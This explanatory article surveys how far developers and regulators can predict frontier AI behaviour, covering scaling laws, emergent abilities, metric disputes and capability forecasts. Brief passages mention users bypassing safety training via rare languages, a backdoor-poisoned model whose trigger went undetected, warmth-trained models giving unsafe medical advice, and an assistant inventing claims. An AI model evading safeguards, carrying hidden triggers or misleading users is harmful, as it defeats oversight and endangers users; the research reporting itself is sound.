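# How far the behaviour of advanced AI systems can be predicted by developers and regulators

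## What it means to predict an AI system

The predictability of an AI system is the extent to which someone can say in advance how it will perform and behave. The question is most pressing for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions in most fields and, once their developers connect them to tools, carry out tasks on a computer as agents with little supervision. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have to decide whether to pay for a training run, and later whether to release the model, before they have seen what it does in use. Customers and regulators face similar decisions with less information.

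### How developers make a model

Programmers write a conventional program line by line, and another programmer can usually read it and work out what it will do. The developers of a large AI model instead write a procedure by which a neural network learns from examples. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The procedure sets these weights automatically, and a large model has billions or trillions of them.

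The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text and images. In pre-training, the model has to predict, for example, the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and "compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations involved.

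Post-training then shapes the model's skills and conduct. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They add filters and tools around the model, run pre-deployment evaluations (tests before release or internal use), and then release the system or use it within the company. After that, they monitor and update it.

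AI systems can behave unexpectedly for several reasons. Training a language model to predict the next word only partly trains it to give people accurate help. Safety training may also fail to carry over to inputs unlike the ones it covered, and users have sometimes got round safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in the training data.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a neural network is software, fully specified in mathematics and code, so a theorist could in principle derive its behaviour. In practice, theory yields little, because the network computes many nested nonlinear steps with millions to trillions of parameters, and the data are messy. Researchers mostly start from a set-up that works, change something and see what happens. The regularities they find tend to hold only in closely related settings.

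Recent studies show that reading a model's behaviour directly from its weights is still far off. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks that play simple video games. Astra correctly named four familiar games every time. For three new games, it recovered the positions of objects on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole. It also picked out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training in all 10 runs, but never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour. The researchers call weight reading "not yet a way to tell what a trained model will do". The results in *Mixed Signals* (2026) were worse. No model could identify what networks for brain and heart recordings had learned to do, and the answers looked like guesses.

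Goworek and colleagues found one kind of network that is easy to read. Astra can write a game-playing network directly, and in one case it used only 815 of the 20,486 available weights. Two models translated that network back into an ordinary program that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. The network was readable because Astra had designed it as a set of rules. Ordinary training produces networks in which nearly every weight has some effect and there is no list of rules to recover.

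### Five things to predict

"Predicting an AI system" covers at least five different jobs, and skill at one says little about skill at another.

| Object of prediction | A typical question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One output | What will the model write in reply to this prompt? | A provider deciding whether to block the prompt |
| Success on one task | Will this car get through the mountains in fog? | The passenger, or a firm choosing the cheapest adequate model |
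| The rate of a behaviour over many uses | In what share of conversations will the model give unsafe medical advice? | A developer about to release the model, and its regulator |
| The abilities of a model not yet trained | What could a model with ten times the compute do? | Whoever pays for the training run or prepares the safeguards |
| The course of the whole field | When will AI be able to do a given job? | Governments, employers, people choosing a career |

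When the behaviour in the third row is unwanted, its share of all responses is the misbehaviour rate. Predicting this rate requires knowing a model's propensities (what it tends to do when nobody forces the outcome) as well as its capabilities (what it can do). Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it produces poor allocations even though it could produce good ones.

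The two also differ mathematically. Greater capability never lowers the chance of success on a task. The standard formula for that chance is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply the chance rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

Too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. Suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best, but an overly cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product to give a hill-shaped curve that peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the limits between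 which it does no harm. As u goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

In tests on six families of language models, propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The researchers had induced the propensities by prompting, so the result is weaker evidence about tendencies that models acquire in training and show without such prompts. Measurement is also still rough. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. One language model wrote each question to fit a particular range of the propensity, and a second model judged the range independently. The two models agreed exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were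 no more than one step apart on 83.2%.

### Predicting whether a result will be good

Users need to know in advance whether an AI system's output will be any good, but they seldom need to know exactly what it will be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023) builds a framework on this idea. A base system does the task, and a predictor, called the "alt" system, uses information about the task, the base system and the user to estimate a validity indicator, which is a measurable feature of the outcome such as correctness, safety or cost. The predictor can be a person, the base system's own stated confidence, or a separate model trained on past test results.

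The paper's main illustration has six self-driving systems, A to F, each with an average success rate of 62.5%, so they tie when ranked by average. But they fail under different conditions. Whether system A's trip will succeed can largely be predicted from how winding the road is, and system B's from fog. Predicting C and D requires both facts. For E and F, even a simple formula that combines both facts predicts little.

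A forecasting score can measure this difference. If each trip either succeeds (1) or fails (0), the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who knows only the average, and so predicts 62.5% every time, will score about 0.23 on all six systems. One who also knows how winding the road is will score much lower on A, but barely lower on B.

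Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any predictor of a given type and budget can reach, where lower scores are better. Predictability therefore depends on the predictor as well as the system. A system's behaviour may look erratic only until someone measures another relevant variable. Some uncertainty can also be irreducible. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even a forecaster who knows the exact odds has an expected squared error of 0.21 per toss.

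Predictability is useful because it lets the owner of A avoid winding roads. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions in which a predictor expects good results the validity envelope. A mediocre system with a known envelope may be more useful than a better one whose failures can't be predicted. They describe a test in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had to put messy data into a standard format. A small separate predictor rejected every item on which it gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures but also rejected 1.5% of the items GPT-3 would have answered correctly. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor, but obtaining it requires running GPT-3 first.

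### Explanation, reliability and control

A model that always fails is perfectly predictable. But someone who can predict a system's outputs can't always predict its errors. If an image classifier answers "cat" to every picture, its next answer is obvious, but predicting when it will be wrong requires recognising cats, which is the task the classifier was meant to do.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats predictability as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, and separates all four from raw capability. It defines predictability narrowly, as whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Zhou and colleagues allow the warning to come from any source, which seems the more useful definition for a regulator, who has little reason to trust a system's assessment of itself.

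Explanations usually come after the event. An engineer may be able to say why a delivery robot lost a parcel, but the owner would rather have known beforehand. Explanations may not even help people anticipate the next failure. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people predict the behaviour of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how accurately people predicted its behaviour. Adding randomness made their predictions worse, but they did not notice.

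Control means being able to stop a system, overrule it or correct it. It depends on prediction, since a supervisor has to know when to step in, but an accurate forecast of harm is of little use to someone who cannot stop the system.

Surprising output is not always a defect, because people use these models partly to get what they could not have produced themselves. A firm that asks for a marketing speech wants it to be original, but needs to be able to predict that it will follow the outline and offend nobody.

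### The thesis of 2022

Much of the later debate goes back to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Anthropic. The paper argued that a large model's average loss over a broad range of text falls so regularly with size, data and compute that developers can predict it in advance with a fitted formula, called a scaling law. It also argued that they cannot use this formula to predict the model's specific abilities and outputs.

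The best-known evidence comes from three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is near zero in smaller models, appears in larger ones, and could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. Any single task contributes very little to the average that makes up the loss, so performance on it can jump while the loss changes smoothly.

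They added that a model's abilities may stay unknown until some input brings them out. To show this, they gave their own models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked who would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm, and it showed similar racial bias. They also argued that outputs are hard to predict even for a fixed prompt. For example, when asked to say something offensive, one assistant replied with a partly invented list of other AI systems' offences.

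This evidence does not fully support the thesis. GPT-3 came in no size between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the addition scores cannot show how sudden the rise was. "Unpredictable" here meant that nobody had predicted these abilities, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could have. A later case does support the point about undiscovered abilities. About two months after Astra's release, researchers at MIT, not OpenAI, first reported that it could read and write network weights. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the skill was a side effect of other training.

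### What developers can see and regulators usually cannot

A developer has the model's weights, training logs, internal test results and records of what users ask, while a regulator usually has only the public product and whatever the company chooses to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and trade secrets, and that they run internal models more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to check it, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a memo for policymakers, observed that private companies, not universities or public bodies, were building these models.

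Outsiders are at a greater disadvantage in making some predictions than others. Anyone with ordinary access to a released model can give it the same task a thousand times and count the successes. But the developer holds the information about what people actually ask, which is needed to estimate a misbehaviour rate in real use, and the results of earlier training runs, which are needed to forecast the next model.

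Even with full access to a new model, developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train it, and tests before release do not reliably predict how the model will behave afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

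## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

Developers of the largest models can usually afford only one attempt at each training run. To reduce the risk, they first train a series of much smaller models, find a formula that fits the results, and use it to predict how the full-size model will perform. This method predicts training loss well, at least for moderate extrapolations. It has had mixed success in predicting particular abilities, and researchers disagree about how reliable it is for that purpose.

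### The scaling law for loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fitted this formula to their losses:

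L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because no predictor can always guess the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

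Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the second term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The third term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Hoffmann and colleagues built a model with these dimensions, Chinchilla, to test their conclusions. It used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the same formula predicts a loss of 1.99, because the larger penalty for limited text outweighs the benefit of size. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

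The loss falls slowly as models and their training data grow. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, would take about a hundred times the compute, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.81. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 16%. It isn't possible to tell from those two percentages whether the larger model can write a working program.

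The accuracy of a scaling law also depends on the training runs used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law which implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for all its models, most of which were also very small. By then, several developers had trained very large models, including GPT-3, on roughly 300 billion tokens each, which was too little text according to the newer law.

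Even the newer law leaves the best balance of model size and training text uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways, which roughly agree at the scales they tested. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, however, one method gives an optimum of 292 trillion tokens and another about 1,426 trillion. The optimum of roughly 20 tokens per parameter also applies only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more text than that, because small models cost less to run afterwards.

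The formula was designed for choosing this balance, and it predicts the loss itself less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and compared its predictions with the results of larger runs. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs widened.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

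The best-known forecast for a commercial model appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c corresponds to E above. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's results. It measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

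OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Using the logarithm reveals a trend long before the ordinary score rises noticeably. On a test that allows one attempt per problem, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and one that succeeds once in fifty both score close to zero, but their log pass rates are far apart.

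The method works only if the small models succeed occasionally. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Performance on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

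OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered abilities that were already faintly present in models trained with a thousandth of the compute. This is useful for planning a product, but much less reassuring to someone worried about a dangerous ability that small models do not show at all. Outsiders cannot repeat the forecast because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute.

OpenAI gave an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of its tasks, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. The answer should depend on the odds, not on whether the person won. In the worked examples, however, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge bets by their outcomes. Accuracy fell with scale in OpenAI's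 earlier models, and anyone extrapolating from them would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Scaling laws in very small models

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scaling laws used to predict large models from small ones hold down to 4 million parameters. A model of that size trains in under an hour on a single chip. Laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were commonly thought to be unreliable, but the paper shows that most researchers don't search hard enough to find them.

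The search is over hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the size of the step the algorithm takes each time it adjusts the weights. The team fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, with 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

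Small models need extensive tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings will therefore get small models that are worse than they should be, by amounts that vary with size, and this noise obscures how loss changes as models grow.

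Tuning does not make forecasts far beyond the data reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out. As N and D grow, the second and third terms of the formula shrink towards zero, so a distant forecast is mostly an estimate of E. Small models have losses well above E, so their results provide little information about its value.

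The researchers compared how quickly two network designs, pre-norm and post-norm, improve as models grow, and found that the predicted winner depended on an assumption about E. Pre-norm was ahead throughout the range they tested. In the fitted curves, post-norm eventually overtakes it if each design has its own value of E, but not if the two share one value. The researchers could not tell from the small models' data which assumption was right, and they advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated final loss alone.

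### Emergent abilities

Predicting a model's loss is mainly useful as a step towards predicting what the model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, which appear only in larger models and which seemed not to be predictable from the loss.

Their cases include the three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues described, and the MMLU benchmark. Models trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations did no better than guessing on MMLU, averaged over all its subjects, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better. Some techniques also helped only larger models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematical word problems only when training had used around 10^23 operations. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer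 worse at new tasks, but helped much larger ones.

A test score that stays flat as models grow can mislead experts about what larger models will do. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google later achieved an above-chance score with PaLM by training the same general kind of model as GPT-3 at a larger scale, using about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

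Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could change, because better data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. They also suggested, before their critics did, that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it did not let them predict when the scores would start to rise.

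### The dispute over metrics

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness of emergent abilities comes from the choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

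| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the number of wrong tokens a model produces falls steadily from 2 to 0.5, while its share of correct answers jumps from 0.11 to 0.60. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but the resulting curves look very much like the published examples of emergence.

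Small tests make abilities even harder to predict because they can miss rare correct answers. A model with p = 0.50 answers correctly about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 200-question test and appear to lack the ability.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how the ability is measured. Accuracy, which counts only fully correct answers, jumped with model size for multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. Measuring accuracy on many more test questions showed that even the smallest models were above chance.

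"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) examined claims that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Many of the claimed cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of those. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the correct option is the model's top choice. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right answer. They could also produce apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough metric.

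This is strong evidence about the origin of many of the famous curves. For a few reasons, it doesn't rule out unpredictable abilities in larger models, although an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that the finding could perhaps end that worry.

The strict metric is often the one people care about. A program that is 95% correct may not run at all. Writing 9,345 instead of 2,345 gets only one digit wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. If an ability is harmful only when every step succeeds, the third column of the table describes the danger, and that column rises abruptly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that jumps on one metric and climbs on another should count as emergent. For forecasting, that label matters less than whether the smooth curve can be converted back into the score people care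 about.

In the ten-token example, the smooth score can be used to predict success, since anyone who knows p can work out p^10. This is harder on real tasks. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task where the model must unscramble the letters of a word. The smooth score, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, was only weakly related to whether the answer was right, and it barely separated easy words from hard ones. Even a perfect forecast of that score would therefore have been of little use for predicting success.

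Some abilities also appear to have thresholds whichever metric is used. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and school mathematics in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

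Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests with two smoother metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved a little earlier, but they do not regard that as real progress, because a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answer is right. What they found is a bend in the curve, not a leap. A bend is still a problem for a forecaster, since no amount of data from models with a loss above 2.2 would reveal where it lies. (The figure belongs to their data and their way of splitting text into tokens, so it cannot be compared with the 1.94 above.)

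Two other papers, which study more artificial settings, also suggest that some jumps are real, but they don't show how common such jumps are in frontier models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a true threshold, though real tasks seldom have such a clean structure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measurements, including the vocabulary and word length of a model's output.

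### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many standard tests are multiple-choice, which makes scores harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five families of models on twelve such tests. They found that training makes the correct answer more probable in a fairly regular way. But the score depends on whether the correct answer is more probable than each of the wrong options, whose probabilities can go up or down.

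Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the correct option a probability of 6% and the three wrong ones 5%, 3% and 1%, with the rest spread over other text it could have written. It gets the point because the correct option is the most probable of the four. A larger model gives the correct option 20% but gives one of the wrong ones, a popular misconception, 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option more than three times the probability that the small model did.

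Each step from the raw probability to the final score weakens the link with scale. The score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options, but the loss includes only the probability of the correct text, so a forecast of the loss is not enough to predict the score. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to fit separate scaling laws for the wrong options. If that works, this part of the problem is one of measurement rather than a basic limit on prediction.

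### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether performance on downstream tasks, which are specific tests of ability, followed a simple trend as training loss fell. They used results for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found such a trend for 18 of them, or 39%.

The other 28 tasks were irregular in different ways. On some, larger models did worse (inverse scaling), and on others performance rose and then fell, or fell and then rose (nonmonotonic). Some showed noisy improvement, and some showed no trend. On the rest, performance stayed flat and then rose sharply. The tasks were well-known tests such as BoolQ and HellaSwag and tasks from BIG-Bench, so irregular behaviour is not limited to puzzles designed to trick models.

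The trends also depended on choices that look harmless, such as the choice of validation data. This is the common sample on which researchers measure loss to compare models trained on different collections of text. When the validation data was a collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the validation data was a sample of code in 100 programming languages, the order reversed, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

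Trends did not always carry over from one research group to another. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and three behaved differently there. Performance on Commonsense QA rose and fell in the first study but followed a scaling law closely in the second. The first study used fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study, but only because the models tested were too similar for one to appear.

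To reach the figure of 39%, Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose scores follow an S-shaped curve fails that standard, even though a forecaster with enough data might fit the curve. The researchers describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods may improve. Gadre and colleagues had mainly reported that the average error over many tasks is predictable. Predicting that average, like predicting the loss, is of little help in predicting results on individual tasks.

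### Newer forecasting methods

A few months later, researchers at Apple came to a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped the loss entirely. They predicted accuracy, Q, directly from compute, C:

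−ln Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. For example, if α is 0.2 and a model has Q = 0.50, then −ln Q is 0.69. With 6.7 times the compute, −ln Q falls to 0.47 and Q rises to 0.62.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted A and α for each of twelve tests using the runs that used less compute, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The error averaged about 2 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The older approach, which predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, often fitted the small models better but had errors of more than 4 points on the large ones. The researchers think that mistakes in the first step grow in the second.

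They don't explain why their formula works, but the ten-token example suggests a possible reason. The logarithm of p^10 is 10 times the logarithm of p, so taking logarithms undoes the distortion that makes accuracy seem to jump. OpenAI did the same when it used the log pass rate.

Krajewski and colleagues' successful forecasts have limits, most of which they list themselves. They dropped runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because those results were too noisy to fit. Forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by test. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so each law applies to only one mix of training data. They also studied models before post-training, which can change scores a great deal.

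*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces formulas with a small neural network. The researchers trained it on records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks, so that it could learn the various ways performance progresses. Its inputs are the accuracies so far and the probabilities that the model being forecast assigns to about 256,000 individual tokens, whereas older methods use only the average loss. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, even though the researchers gave the standard law the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have.

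The network also estimates its own uncertainty. The ranges that should have contained the true result 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data, including one with a different type of architecture. It predicted some tasks poorly, such as BoolQ, where its average error of 5.3 points was not much better than the 7.0 that comes from always guessing the task's average score. Its main limitation here is that it needs data from the first 20% of a training run, so it can help a developer decide whether to stop a run early but not whether to start one.

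Models with the same pre-training compute can differ widely after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score that only the top 2% of models at a given level of compute exceed. It uses about 7,000 models, most of them open models that many different groups had adapted. For models pre-trained with 10^24 operations, the estimated score is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

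To check the method, the researchers fitted the ceiling to older models and compared it with newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models above the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so newer models did better than forecast for the same compute. This makes compute a less reliable stand-in for ability, which is how some laws use it. The check covered only levels of compute that the older models had already reached, so it shows how well the ceiling holds over time but not whether it holds for a model larger than any in the data.

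### Why the studies disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho found that most of the 46 tasks they studied do not scale predictably, while Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found that all twelve of theirs did. Both findings can be right because the studies used different setups. Krajewski and colleagues used one network design, one training recipe and a fixed mix of data, and varied only the size of the model and the amount of text. Lourie, Hu and Cho used models trained on several collections of text, then compared them with models from another group. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but may not if the data differs, as the CoQA example shows.

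The choice of tasks matters too. The Apple team picked twelve popular tests on which its models made clear progress, and left out the near-chance results where a sudden rise would begin. The 46 tasks included many on which small models do little better than chance. The two studies also used different standards of success, since an S-shaped curve counts as a good fit in one and an irregularity in the other.

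An extrapolation by a factor of 6.7 is also short compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast. The largest runs in the Apple study used about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a sixtieth of what Google used to train PaLM in 2022. The 2026 work on very small models and on learned forecasts used even smaller models. The public evidence about predicting abilities comes almost entirely from models far below the frontier, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same patterns hold at the frontier.

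A developer that keeps its training recipe stable is in a similar position to the Apple team, and can probably forecast its next model's scores on established tests to within a few points. Developers often change the data, though, and lose part of that advantage when they do. A regulator or customer comparing models from several companies has results more like those of Lourie, Hu and Cho. The data and test formats differ, and there is no fitted curve.

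Developers and regulators cannot use these methods to predict an ability that nobody has written a test for, or one on which every existing model scores zero. Somebody has to think of measuring the ability first, and a scaling law then needs a series of scores to extend.

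## Forecasting when new capabilities will arrive

Many planners need to know when a new capability will arrive, but scaling laws do not predict this. For example, a government preparing for AI systems that can do a month of programming unaided would want to know whether to expect them next year or next decade.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate when a capability will arrive. They can measure successive models as companies release them and extend the trend, or they can ask AI experts or forecasters with a good record on other subjects and combine the answers. Extending the trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at about the same rate, and that the measurement will still work on much stronger models. The second method assumes that the people asked know something the trend doesn't reflect and can turn it into a sensible probability.

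### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

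METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(a(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's horizon. The formula is the standard one for capability, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty.

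A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

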